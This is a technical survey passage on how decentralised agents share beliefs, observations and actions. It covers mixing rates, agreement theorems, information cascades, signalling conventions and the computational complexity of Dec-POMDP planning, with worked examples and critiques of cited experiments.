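For the first two rounds, C's own signal outweighs those of A and B combined, so C names whatever it saw. From the third round on, A and B together can outweigh C's signal, and C always names the majority state. C's confidence takes much longer to become correct than its decision does.

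The differences between agents shrink to 2/3 of their size in each round. This factor is the mixing rate λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix in absolute value. With equal weights on a graph where every pair is connected, λ₂ is 0 and the agents agree after one round. On a line of 100 agents that give each neighbour a weight of 1/3, λ₂ is about 0.99967, so reducing the differences tenfold takes about 7,000 rounds, while relayed observations would cross the line in 99 steps.

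If relayed observations are labelled, each edge has to carry each one only once, so the load doesn't grow exponentially with each hop. Kayaalp and colleagues reject relaying because they expect that exponential growth. Whether sending beliefs protects privacy, which they count as another advantage, depends on the observations. On the line, for example, a first message that favours state 1 reveals that its sender saw a 1.

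### A gap that never closes

In practice, the agents receive a new signal at every step and combine their beliefs only once before the next, so old signals have nearly the right weights but recent ones don't. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) proves that the misweighted recent signals still matter even if the hidden state never changes and evidence keeps accumulating. This holds for every method that passes information from neighbour to neighbour, whatever messages it uses.

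Their argument assumes the best case, in which each agent has all the raw observations that could have reached it. An agent's probability of error then falls at the same exponential rate as that of a central decision maker with all the data, but the ratio of the two probabilities does not go to one. For example, e^(−t) and 100e^(−t) shrink at the same rate, but the second is always 100 times the first. Geometric averaging does worse than this best case.

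The ratio on the line comes from signals that are still in transit. Suppose the state is fixed, each agent gets a new signal at every step, and an agent receives its neighbours' current signals within the same step. C then always has every signal except A's latest. After three steps, C has eight signals and the pooled team has nine, so C's best error probability is 0.033 and the team's is 0.020. After any odd number of steps, C's error is more than 1.5 times the team's. After an even number they are equal, because the missing signal could at most produce a tie. At the end of a line of ten agents, 36 signals are always in transit. Both errors go to zero, but the end agent's eventually stays about 3,000 times as high as the team's.

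Decentralised agents that estimate a number from noisy data, by contrast, can match the central estimate in the long run, which may be why the gap in decision problems went unnoticed for so long. When the error is tiny, a 3,000-fold gap matters little unless errors are very harmful or the agents have to decide early.

### How far beliefs stray from the pooled belief

When the hidden state changes, old evidence loses its value and errors cannot shrink to zero. Kayaalp and colleagues measure an agent's loss by J, the average of ln(b(s)/b_k(s)), where s is the true state, b the pooled belief and b_k the agent's own. J is zero if the two beliefs always agree. Their first theorem bounds it in the long run:

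J ≤ 2√K β λ B / (1 − κ) + (K − d_min) τ / (1 − κ), where λ = max(|1 − K/β|, λ₂)

The first term comes from imperfect averaging:

- B is the largest absolute value that the logarithm of any observation's likelihood can take. For a signal that is right with probability 0.8, it is |ln 0.2| ≈ 1.61. More decisive observations do more damage when they have the wrong weight.
- λ is large if the graph mixes slowly or if β is far from K.
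- κ measures how much of the past the environment preserves. It is 0 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 1 if the state never changes. A small κ helps because the environment makes old disagreements irrelevant.

The second term comes from unknown actions:

- τ limits how much the predicted transition probabilities can change, in logarithms, when an agent learns the actions of agents one hop further out.
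- d_min is the size of the smallest neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. K − d_min is a worst case. If every agent has N neighbours, log K / log N can replace it.

If all pairs of agents are connected, all weights are 1/K, and β = K, then λ = 0 and d_min = K. Both terms are then zero, so every agent holds exactly the pooled belief.

Outside this case the bound is loose. On the line with β = 3 and a state that flips with probability 0.1 per step, κ = 0.8. Actions don't affect the state here, so τ = 0, and the bound on J is about 56. An agent that ignored all evidence and always reported 0.5 would have a J of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For the bound to fall below that, λ₂ would have to be under 0.0083, which requires an almost completely connected graph. If the state never changes, κ = 1 and the bound is infinite. The theorem helps identify what makes disagreement grow, but gives little information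 about how large it is on a sparse graph.

The averaging over unknown actions is also somewhat questionable. To predict what an unseen agent did in state s, agent k assumes that the other agent knew the state was s. *Interactive POMDP Lite* makes the same assumption, which is reasonable only when the other agents have good sensors.

### Learning values from shared beliefs

Kayaalp and colleagues use these beliefs to evaluate a fixed joint policy, meaning that the agents learn how much reward it will earn from each belief. Each agent sees only its own rewards, but the aim is the value of the average reward over the team. Agent k estimates this value as V(b) = φ(b)·w_k, where φ(b) is a list of features of the belief and w_k a list of parameters. After each step it computes the error in its prediction,

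δ_k = r_k + γ V(η_k) − V(b_k)

where r_k is its reward and η_k its prediction for the next step. It adjusts w_k in proportion to δ_k, shrinks it slightly (by an amount that a constant ρ sets), and then replaces it with a weighted average over its neighbourhood, this time an arithmetic one. Through the averaging, information about everyone's rewards spreads without anyone sending a reward. The agents thus exchange two kinds of vectors at every step, a belief and a set of parameters.

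Two further theorems bound the agents' parameters. The distance between each agent's parameters and the average across agents is at most proportional to α λ₂/(1 − λ₂), where α is the learning rate. The fraction λ₂/(1 − λ₂) is 2 for the line of three and about 3,000 for the line of 100, so a long line needs a very small learning rate to keep the parameters close. The average also stays within a bounded distance of a baseline that pools all observations and actions during training but lets agents act on their local beliefs. This bound is proportional to a limit on how much the beliefs disagree, and is zero on the complete graph.

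In the simulation, eight sensors at fixed random places on a 10 × 10 grid try to hit a moving target with jamming beams. Each sensor observes the target less accurately at greater distances. It aims at the most probable cell under its belief and earns a reward of 1 for a hit and 0.2 for a near miss. The target tends to move to cells close to its previous position and at least four cells from the sensors' average aim. Nearby sensors give each other larger weights, and distant pairs do not communicate. In results averaged over three runs with β = 8, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, the sensors' parameters quickly became similar, and their squared prediction errors were comparable to those of the centrally trained baseline.

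A version that was centralized in both training and execution had larger errors than either of the others. Kayaalp and colleagues explain that the comparison is unfair because this version's sensors act on the pooled belief, so it evaluates a different policy. Small errors also don't show that a policy is good. If the sensors never came near the target, all rewards would be zero, and parameters of zero would predict them perfectly. Kayaalp and colleagues report neither how often the sensors hit the target nor how close their beliefs came to the pooled belief.

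The simulation also does not meet the theorems' conditions, which require ρ to exceed roughly 0.7γ when the features are the beliefs themselves, as they are here. Its ρ of 0.0001 is thousands of times too small for any ordinary discount factor. Because each sensor aims at the most probable cell, its prediction step treats all sensors beyond its neighbourhood as hitting the target exactly, which distorts its forecast of where the target will flee.

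### From evaluating a policy to improving one

*Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025) extends this work to agents that also improve their policies. It uses an actor-critic method, in which one set of parameters, the critic, estimates values as before, and another, the actor, determines the policy and is updated using the critic's errors. The agents run one round of belief sharing before each learning step, whereas an earlier method ran many.

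The belief update needs no transition model. Each agent raises its old belief to the power 1 − σ and multiplies it by the new likelihood, so evidence from n steps ago counts only (1 − σ)^n as much. The agents then take a geometric average of their beliefs. Finally, each agent assigns probability 1 to the most probable state. Only the order of the states by probability matters, so the method omits the factor β, which would multiply all log-odds equally and leave that order unchanged.

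The forgetting rate σ should fit how often the state changes. If the state changes with probability on the order of ε per step, Zhaikhan and colleagues set σ proportional to 1/ln(1/ε). The long-run probability of picking the wrong state is then at most on the order of ε ln(1/ε) for small ε. This bound falls more slowly than ε. Halving ε from 0.25 to 0.125, the two values in their experiments, lowers the bound by only a quarter.

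They conclude that in slowly changing environments, the learned policy can come arbitrarily close to what the same algorithm would learn if it saw the state. Their proof shows only that the gap between the two sets of parameters stays finite, because the bound contains a product of two constants that does not shrink as ε goes to zero.

In the experiment, a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left, and the hidden state is the piston under the ball. Each piston sees the ball only when the ball is above it or an adjacent piston. The agents' estimate matched the true position most of the time but lagged for a few steps after each move. Their rewards were close to those of agents that saw the ball's position, and closer for ε = 0.125 than for ε = 0.25. The result is encouraging, particularly because the pistons treated not seeing the ball as no evidence, even though it rules out up to three positions.

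Rounding every belief to certainty would hurt performance in tasks such as the decentralised tiger problem, where an agent must judge whether it is sure enough to stop listening.

### What a belief can hide

All the losses so far come from how agents combine beliefs, but a belief can also omit something that matters even when both agents reason perfectly. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives the standard example. Two agents each flip a fair coin in private, and the hidden state is the exclusive-or of the two results, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whatever its own coin shows, each agent believes the state is 1 with probability one half. Both announce 0.5, so they agree immediately but learn nothing, and further announcements don't help. If each had sent its observation, a single bit, both would have known the state.

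In this example, each agent's information is useless alone but decisive when combined with the other's. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this can't happen if the private signals are independent given the state, as in A–B–C. Given everything already announced, the signals together then reduce uncertainty about the state by at most the sum of the reductions each would give alone. Once n agents roughly agree, each one's remaining information would reduce uncertainty by at most some small ε, so all of it together would reduce it by at most nε.

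The agents can avoid the problem with the coins by reporting beliefs about a larger hidden state, the pair of coin results, which has four possible values. An agent whose coin shows 1 gives probability one half to each of the two pairs consistent with that result, and combining the two agents' beliefs identifies the pair. But with n agents and n coins, each belief covers 2^n states, even though each observation is only one bit.

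*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example in which a reported probability doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it. Two people want to predict the next toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. One has seen three heads and a tail, and believes the next toss will be heads with probability 2/3. The other reports 1/3. If the second person has seen a single tail, the first should move to 4/7, but if the second has seen a head and three tails, the first should move to 1/2. A report of the second person's full distribution over the coin's bias would have distinguished the two cases.

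### Agreement

The same paper proves that rational people cannot agree to disagree. Suppose two agents start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge, so that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Then q₁ = q₂. To prove this, let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge. P splits into separate cases that agent 1 can tell apart, and agent 1's probability must be q₁ in each of them, or else q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is an average over these cases, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for agent 2 gives q₂, so the two are equal.

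Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two agents agree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The event is that the state is 1 or 4, and the true state is 1. Agent 1 gives the event probability 1/2 and agent 2 gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability in advance.

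Suppose they now announce their beliefs. Agent 1's announcement of 1/2 gives no new information, because it would be the same in either case. Agent 2's announcement of 1/3 rules out state 4 for everyone. If the state were 3, agent 1 would now know it and lower its belief to 0. Instead it repeats 1/2. From this unchanged belief, agent 2 learns that the state is 1 or 2, and moves to 1/2 as well.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that such exchanges always end in agreement. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the result, two agents that can distinguish n₁ and n₂ cases respectively agree in fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps. Until the last step, they may keep repeating the same conflicting numbers. The result also carries over to networks. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) presents a theorem of Gale and Kariv that Bayesian neighbours eventually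 choose equally good actions, whatever their signals, so if their actions still differ, they are indifferent between them.

Agreement can still be wrong, as the two coins show. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. If the probabilities are picked at random, one exchange of beliefs almost surely leads to the same result as exchanging all the information, because different observations then nearly always lead to different beliefs, and the observation can be inferred from the belief. If the second agent's coin shows 1 with probability 0.501, the first agent announces 0.499 or 0.501 depending on its own result, and the second can work out the state. This requires announcing three decimals, since rounding to two gives 0.50 in both cases. The proof that such cases are rare assumes that agents exchange exact real numbers, which communication channels don't carry.

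### Sharing beliefs while acting

The agreement results concern a fixed state. *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern in Decentralized Control* (Yüksel, 2009) treats a team that controls a changing state. If the agents' observation errors are independent and they agree on a belief about the state at every step, they can plan as well as if they had shared all observations. In either case, they don't need to report their actions.

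Yüksel also derives a lower bound on communication between two agents. On average, an agent must receive at least as many bits as its remaining uncertainty about the new common belief, given the old one and its own observation. If each agent gets one signal that is right with probability 0.8, this bound is 0.90 bits, and sending the signal itself takes no more. Agreeing on a belief takes fewer bits than sharing observations when the observations contain irrelevant detail. If each signal came with ten random bits, sharing observations would take 10.9 bits, while agreeing on a belief would still take 0.90.

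If the agents share only every k steps, they have to exchange their actions and their beliefs about the states in between, as well as their current beliefs. Suppose two agents each receive signal 1, and then the state flips with probability 0.1 before they communicate. Each now believes in state 1 with probability 0.74, and adding their log-odds gives 0.890. Pooling at the time of the signals gives 0.941, which the possible flip reduces to the correct belief of 0.853. Adding the log-odds gives the wrong answer because it treats the two beliefs as independent evidence about the current state, when both depend on the same earlier state and the same possible flip.

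### Exact inference on a network

An agent that knew the graph and everyone's signal probabilities could in principle avoid all double counting by working out which combinations of signals would have produced the beliefs it heard. Hązła and colleagues study agents that each receive one private signal, announce their beliefs to their neighbours in every round, and update by Bayes' rule. They show that computing an agent's belief after two rounds is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

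The proof builds a network around one of those problems, exact cover, which is the problem of deciding whether some sets can be chosen from a given list so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. The proof uses the version in which each element appears in exactly three sets. The network has an agent for each set, which receives a binary signal, and an agent for each element, which hears the agents for the three sets containing it. All element agents also hear one extra agent, whose signal counts as much as two set signals. The agent in question hears only the element agents.

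An element agent reports a particular belief if either the extra signal was 0 and all three of its sets had signal 1, or the extra signal was 1 and just one of them did. When all element agents report this belief, the second explanation requires the sets with signal 1 to form an exact cover. Hązła and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the second explanation is far more likely if such a cover exists, and so that the two explanations point to opposite states. To know which state is almost certain, the agent has to find out whether an exact cover exists, so even an approximate belief is just as hard to compute. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), by the same group, strengthens the result for agents that announce only the state they consider most likely. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount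 of memory, however long it takes.

These are worst cases, and the proof relies on signals that are exponentially unlikely. It is not known whether typical networks are hard. The general algorithm from Hązła and colleagues crosses out combinations of signals that don't fit what the agent has heard. It is slow: with binary signals, states and actions, it needs on the order of 200 million operations for 10 agents and 900 trillion for 20.

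Inference is much easier in a transitive network, where an agent hears directly from everyone who influences its neighbours, so it can consider each neighbour's possible signals separately. It is also easy in the line A–B–C, which is not transitive, because the line has no cycles and C can recover A's log-odds by subtraction. Computation stays manageable in a network of any size if only a limited number of agents can influence any one agent.

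Kayaalp and colleagues cite this hardness as a reason for approximating the pooled belief by averaging. The hardness arises because the agents send beliefs. If the element agents in the exact-cover network instead forwarded the signals they had heard, with labels, the last agent would only have to add up one log-odds term for each set and one for the extra agent.

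## Messages that carry actions

When an agent in the line A–B–C acts by naming a state, it rounds its belief to 0 or 1. An action is therefore a less precise message than a belief, but it is often shorter, and agents that can watch each other don't need a channel to send it. Amato distinguishes this implicit communication from explicit communication, in which agents have separate actions for sending messages.

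A receiver can use another agent's action in two ways. One is to put it into the prediction step, which needs the joint action. Suppose two robots push a heavy box that moves with probability 0.9 if both push and never otherwise. One robot has pushed and thinks there is an even chance that the other did too, so it believes that the box has moved with probability 0.45. Once it learns the other's action, that probability becomes 0.9 if the other pushed and 0 if it didn't. It doesn't need to know why the other robot acted as it did. Kayaalp and colleagues' agents use their neighbours' actions only in this way.

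If the receiver knows the sender's policy, it can also treat the action as evidence about what the sender observed. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) draws the same distinction for "scouting" actions, which all agents can see. Some information comes back through the environment, and some is in the choice of action itself. The hidden state in A–B–C never changes, so there the action matters only as evidence.

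### From the action back to the observation

Let π_j(a | o) be the probability that agent j takes action a after observing o. An agent that sees a_j can work backwards with Bayes' rule:

Pr(o | a_j) = π_j(a_j | o) Pr(o) / Σ_{o′} π_j(a_j | o′) Pr(o′)

To update its belief about the hidden state, it needs the probability of the action in each state:

Pr(a_j | s) = Σ_o π_j(a_j | o) O_j(o | s)

b′(s) ∝ b(s) Pr(a_j | s)

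This last factor is missing from Chen and Vasal's update for action messages. If A names the signal it receives, each action is consistent with only one observation, so B recovers A's signal exactly.

The inversion loses information when several observations lead to the same action. Suppose A has three signals and reports the majority value. Its answer is right with probability 0.896, so an answer of 1 adds ln(0.896/0.104) ≈ 2.15 to B's log-odds. The signals themselves would have added 4.16 if all three were 1, and 1.39 if only two were. If B has two signals of its own, both 0, they contribute −2.77. B then rejects A's answer of 1 every time, even when A has seen three 1s and B should accept it.

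Some actions reveal nothing about what the agent has observed. In the decentralised tiger problem, an agent whose policy is to listen twice before opening a door will listen a second time whichever side it heard the tiger on, so a partner who sees this action learns nothing about where the tiger is.

### Where the line loses A's signal

Suppose that in the graph A–B–C, A names its signal, B sees A's answer and then names a state, and C sees only B's answer. B can infer A's signal. With probability 0.68 the two signals agree, and B names the state they indicate, which is favored by odds of 16 to 1. With probability 0.32 the signals disagree and cancel out, so B has no reason to prefer either state.

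If B breaks such ties by following its own signal, its answer always matches that signal, and C learns nothing about A's signal. If B tosses a coin instead, its answer is right with probability 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, which makes it exactly as informative as one signal. In both cases C has the equivalent of two signals, its own and B's answer, so it is right with probability 0.8, as it would be alone. The same holds for every later agent in a longer line.

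The loss occurs when B acts, because B's log-odds can take three values (2 ln 4, 0 and −2 ln 4) but B has only two actions. C should follow B when A and B agreed and ignore B when they didn't, but it cannot tell these cases apart. If B could abstain, and did so whenever the signals cancelled out, C would be right with probability 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896, the same as with all three signals.

### Information cascades

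Seeing more actions helps less than one might expect. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies a long queue of agents, each of whom sees all earlier actions but none of the earlier signals. Each agent cares only about being right itself, and tosses a coin if it is indifferent. Banerjee independently reached similar conclusions in the same year.

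Suppose each agent's signal is correct with probability 0.8. The first agent names its signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first agent's action, and otherwise tosses a coin. Both name 1 with probability 0.64 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.72 if the state is 1, and 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.12 if it is 0, so after seeing two 1s the odds of state 1 are 6 to 1. A signal of 0 divides these odds by 4, which still leaves 1.5 to 1, so the third agent names 1 whatever its signal is. Its action therefore carries no information, and every later agent is in the same position and also names 1, which is called an informational cascade.

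If the first two actions differ, the two signals must have been opposite, so they cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If no cascade has started, the next two agents start a correct one with probability 0.72, a wrong one with probability 0.12, and none with probability 0.16. The queue therefore ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.72/0.84 = 6/7 and in the wrong one with probability 1/7. For general accuracy p, Bikhchandani and his co-authors give the probability of a correct cascade as p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). The chance that ten agents act without starting a cascade is 0.16⁵, or about 1 in 10,000.

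An agent that sees a thousand others all name 1 should assign state 1 a probability of only 6/7. The thousand actions add ln 6 ≈ 1.79 to its log-odds, about as much as 1.3 signals, whereas a thousand visible signals would make it practically certain. Watching the queue raises the agent's accuracy from 0.8, its accuracy when acting alone, to 0.857. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and Welch calculate that such queues achieve less than half the possible gain, however accurate the signals are.

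The tie-breaking rule strongly affects the probability of a wrong cascade. If indifferent agents follow their own signals, two identical actions at the start always reflect two identical signals, and the probability falls from 1/7 to 1/17. Cascades are also fragile, because one public signal of 0 would cut the odds from 6:1 to 1.5:1, and the next agent would go back to following its own signal.

### What prevents cascades

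A cascade starts once the public evidence outweighs the strongest signal any agent could receive. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, show that a queue can settle on the wrong action if and only if private signals have bounded strength. For example, a signal x between 0 and 1 with density 2x in state 1 and 2(1 − x) in state 0 multiplies the odds of state 1 by x/(1 − x), which can be arbitrarily large or small. If the public odds are 6 to 1 in favour of state 1, an agent with x below 1/7 still names 0. This happens with probability 13/49 if the herd is wrong and 1/49 if it is right, so dissent is strong evidence that the herd is wrong. According to the survey, such learning can still be very slow.

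A richer set of actions can also help. If agents can name any number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the true state, each agent does best to name its exact belief, from which later agents can infer its signal. But adding only a few actions can make matters worse. Suppose signals have accuracy 0.7. If the first agent can choose only 0 or 1, it names its signal and has an expected loss of 0.3. If it can also choose ½, it does so whatever its signal, because its loss is then 0.25 for certain, and every later agent does the same.

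Another remedy is to stop some agents from seeing the others' actions. If the first nine agents act in isolation, the tenth sees nine independent signals and is right with probability 0.98. The nine give about 0.38 fewer right answers in total than they would in an open queue, but each later agent's probability of being right rises by at least 0.12, so four later agents make up the loss. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, proved that agents can converge on the truth even with bounded signals in some networks where poorly informed agents of this kind keep appearing. Sparse observation alone isn't enough, because if signals are bounded and every agent sees the action of one randomly chosen predecessor, the observed action eventually becomes more reliable than any agent's own signal and learning stops.

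Agents can also avoid wrong cascades by ignoring the others only occasionally, as Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) show in *How fragile are information cascades?* Under the best policy, the agent at position t relies on its own signal alone with probability c/t, for some constant c, and the probability of error falls in proportion to 1/t. An agent that ignores the others accepts a worse chance of being right for the benefit of those behind it, which a selfish agent would not do but a member of a team with a shared reward might.

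### Choosing an action in order to signal

In A–B–C, a convention between B and C can recover part of A's signal. Suppose they agree in advance that B names 0 whenever its signal and A's differ. B then names 1 only if both signals are 1, so C should name 1 whenever B does. If B names 0, the odds of state 1 are 0.36 to 0.96, or 3 to 8. A signal of 1 turns these into 3 to 2, so C follows its own signal. C's probability of being right is

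- 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.928 if the state is 1;
- 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768 if the state is 0.

The average is 0.848, which is half of the possible improvement from 0.8 to 0.896. No other rule for B's two actions does better. If the team also earns a reward for B's answer, the convention doesn't reduce it, because B uses the convention only when it is indifferent between the two answers. But C has to know about the convention. If C assumed that B tossed a coin when indifferent, and tossed a coin itself whenever B's answer contradicted its own signal, it would be right with probability 0.8.

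Signalling lowers the immediate expected reward when the informative action is not the best one at the time. In the queue example, now with a shared reward of 1 for each right answer, C chooses after A and B have both named 1. If C's signal is 0, it assigns probability 0.6 to state 1, so naming 0 to reveal the signal lowers its chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.4. C's signal will be 0 with probability 2/7, so always naming its signal lowers the expected reward from C's answer by 0.2 × 2/7 ≈ 0.057.

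The fourth agent, D, benefits if it knows that C is doing this. With probability 5/7, C's signal supports the first two actions, and D can be right with probability 0.96. Otherwise D follows its own signal and is right with probability 0.8. D's overall accuracy rises from 0.857 to 0.914, a gain of 0.057, which equals C's loss. A fifth agent gains 0.066, so the team should use this convention if at least two agents come after C.

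Robots can also signal through movement. In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) trained simulated predators to catch a prey that could move faster than them. The trained predators caught slow prey about as well as a hand-written encircling strategy did, and outperformed it when the prey was faster. They also outperformed predators trained without seeing their teammates. Grupen and colleagues suggest that the predators communicate by adjusting their positions to one another. The experiment is weak evidence of signalling in the sense used here, because each predator saw the complete state and had no private observation to convey. Predators that only reacted well to their teammates' positions would have produced the same results.

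### Announcing an action before or after taking it

In the task where two agents must both name the state, neighbours A and B succeed with probability 0.64 if each follows its own signal. If A announces its intended answer before they act and B copies it, they succeed with probability 0.8. If A reports its answer only after both have acted, the message comes too late to help.

A receiver can use a past action directly in its prediction step because the action has already happened. An intended action is useful in the same way only if the sender carries it out, and the sender may change its mind after receiving replies. If A intends to name 1 and B intends to name 0, and each switches to match the other, they still disagree. To agree, one must keep its choice while the other switches, as in LID-JESP, where two neighbours never change their policies in the same cycle.

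In *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (2023), agents exchange intended actions over several rounds and carry out only those from the last round. Training rewards them for improving their intentions from one round to the next. In *Planning-Aware Communication for Decentralised Multi-Robot Coordination* (Best, Forrai and colleagues, 2018), robots send probability distributions over sequences of future actions, and request an update from another robot when they expect the update to be informative enough.

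In *Improving Uncoordinated Collaboration in Partially Observable Domains with Imperfect Simultaneous Action Communication*, Valtazanos and Steedman (2014) had agents broadcast each action while carrying it out, so the message arrived one step late. The receivers used these messages to predict what their teammates would do. The researchers preferred actions to observations partly because teammates with different designs might interpret an observation differently, and partly because lost or late observations leave an agent with an outdated picture of the world.

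In a box-pushing task, pairs of agents with these messages earned more than pairs without them at every level of noise, even when every message was lost. Lost messages cannot inform anyone, so at least some of this advantage must have come from something else, such as other differences between the planners. In a harder task, two robots, each with 175 actions, had to carry a tray together across a kitchen. Messages helped until the probability of loss, delay or corruption reached about 0.6. Above that, pairs with messages did worse than pairs without them.

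### Sharing observations or sharing decisions

Agents that don't communicate can know what their teammates are doing only if they all choose actions from the same information and ignore their private observations. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2016), in *Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication*, compared a planner that does this with one that uses private observations and guesses the others' actions. Over 100 steps, the second planner did better in the decentralised tiger problem (−174 against −207) and a Mars rover task (110 against 44), but worse when two robots had to meet on a 3 × 3 grid (6.9 against 15.6). Their own planner also uses private observations but keeps better track of what the other agent might believe, and it beat both in all three tasks.

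Action messages might offer a way out of this choice. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested them directly against shared observations in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*. At each step, every agent works out which joint action would be best for the whole team given its own observations alone, and sends that joint action as a suggestion. One agent acts as coordinator. It does the following:

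1. For each teammate, it keeps a list of the beliefs that teammate might hold, with one new entry for every observation the teammate could have made.
2. It deletes every belief that would have led to a different suggestion.
3. It multiplies the remaining beliefs with its own, state by state, and selects the combination that the most possible histories lead to.
4. It looks up the best joint action for this pooled belief, and all agents carry it out.

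The researchers ran each method 2,000 times on versions of seven standard tasks (the tiger problem, a broadcast channel, two meeting tasks on small grids, box pushing, a wireless network and the Mars rovers) and on a larger meeting task with 27 locations. They made some tasks harder because one agent's observations were often enough in the originals. The table shows average discounted rewards for two agents in some of these tasks. In the column "One agent decides", a single agent controls the whole team using only its own observations.

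| Task | Observations shared | Suggestions shared | One agent decides | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
| Wireless network | −152.8 | −153.0 | −152.8 | −219.8 |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Meeting, 27 locations | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box pushing | 222.9 | 223.0 | 199.6 | 163.6 |
| Box pushing, noisy observations | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 138.5 |
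| Mars rovers, random start | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

In the tiger problem, sending suggested actions works almost as well as sending observations because an agent's suggestion reveals what it observed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lone decision-maker does best by listening once and then opening a door, so its suggestion shows which side it heard the tiger on. The wireless task can't be used to compare the two message types, since having one agent's observations is as good as having everyone's. The agents only need to follow the same plan.

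The losses are largest where many beliefs lead to the same suggestion. In box pushing with noisy observations, the coordinator's list grew to an average of 192 possible beliefs, close to its limit of 200. In the Mars task with a random start, the list reached only two, but the reward still fell by 17 per cent. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested a version in which agents send the index of the part of their plan that applies to their belief, which distinguishes between beliefs that lead to the same action. This version scored 23.9 in the Mars task, the same as shared observations, so the loss there arose because suggested actions don't distinguish between those beliefs.

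Multiplying beliefs causes a separate loss because it counts the agents' common past more than once. In one version of the meeting task on a 2 × 2 grid, the score fell from 5.8 to 5.3 even when the coordinator received the agents' true beliefs. Suggestions did no worse than 5.3.

The experiments assumed that sending messages carries no penalty, that messages always arrive, and that the coordinator knows every agent's policy. A suggestion can also use more bandwidth than an observation. The tiger problem has nine possible joint actions but only two possible observations, so a suggestion takes about 3.2 bits and an observation takes one.

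## How sharing changes the difficulty of finding good policies

Messages can improve a team's decisions and make good policies much easier to compute. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agents could look up the best joint action because a planner had already solved the problem with pooled information. Without pooling, the problem belongs to a harder class.

### Planning with and without pooled observations

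Bernstein and colleagues ask whether some policy earns at least a given total reward over a fixed number of steps, fewer than the number of states. For an MDP, a computer can answer this question in polynomial time. For a POMDP, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In the worst case, exact planners need exponential time for POMDPs and most likely doubly exponential time for Dec-POMDPs.

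Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and act five times with an observation between actions. If they pool their observations, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 joint histories. The planner works backwards from the longest histories, choosing the best of four joint actions after each one, so it evaluates 1,364 options. If they don't pool their observations, each agent has 31 histories of its own and 2³¹ possible policies, which makes 2⁶² ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. Agent 1 doesn't know which history agent 2 has, so its best action depends on what agent 2 would do after each of them, and vice versa. The planner therefore can't choose actions one history at a time and has to compare whole policies.

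Bernstein and colleagues' proof relies on this need for policies to fit together. It starts from the tiling problem, which is to decide whether a given set of square tile types can cover an n × n grid, with a particular type in the corner and rules about which types may be adjacent. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment draws two squares of the grid at random and shows one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile type for its square. The team loses 1 if both agents saw the same square but named different types, if the types for two adjacent squares don't fit, or if the corner gets the wrong type. Otherwise it earns 0. The team can be certain of earning 0 only if both agents follow the same valid tiling. On a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, showing the positions takes only 40 steps, but each agent's policy has to cover more than a million squares.

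In a Dec-MDP, the agents' observations together always reveal the state, but planning is still NEXP-complete for three or more agents when they can't pool what they see. To prove this, Bernstein and colleagues take a two-agent Dec-POMDP and add a third agent that sees the state but can't affect anything. If this agent could broadcast what it sees, the team would have an ordinary MDP.

Independence between agents can also make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that solving a Dec-MDP is only NP-complete if each agent affects and observes just its own part of the state. A policy then needs an entry for each local state and step, instead of one for each history. They left open whether independence also helps when the observations together don't reveal the state, as in the ND-POMDP.

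### Who knows what, and when

Between full pooling and no sharing lie many information structures, which specify what each agent knows at each step. Control theorists classify them by asking whether an agent knows what the agents who influenced it knew. For this purpose they count each agent at each step as a separate decision-maker, so three agents acting over ten steps are 30 decision-makers. The following definitions are close to those of Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*:

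- In a classical structure, all agents have the same information and forget nothing. If A, B and C pool every signal at once, their structure is classical.
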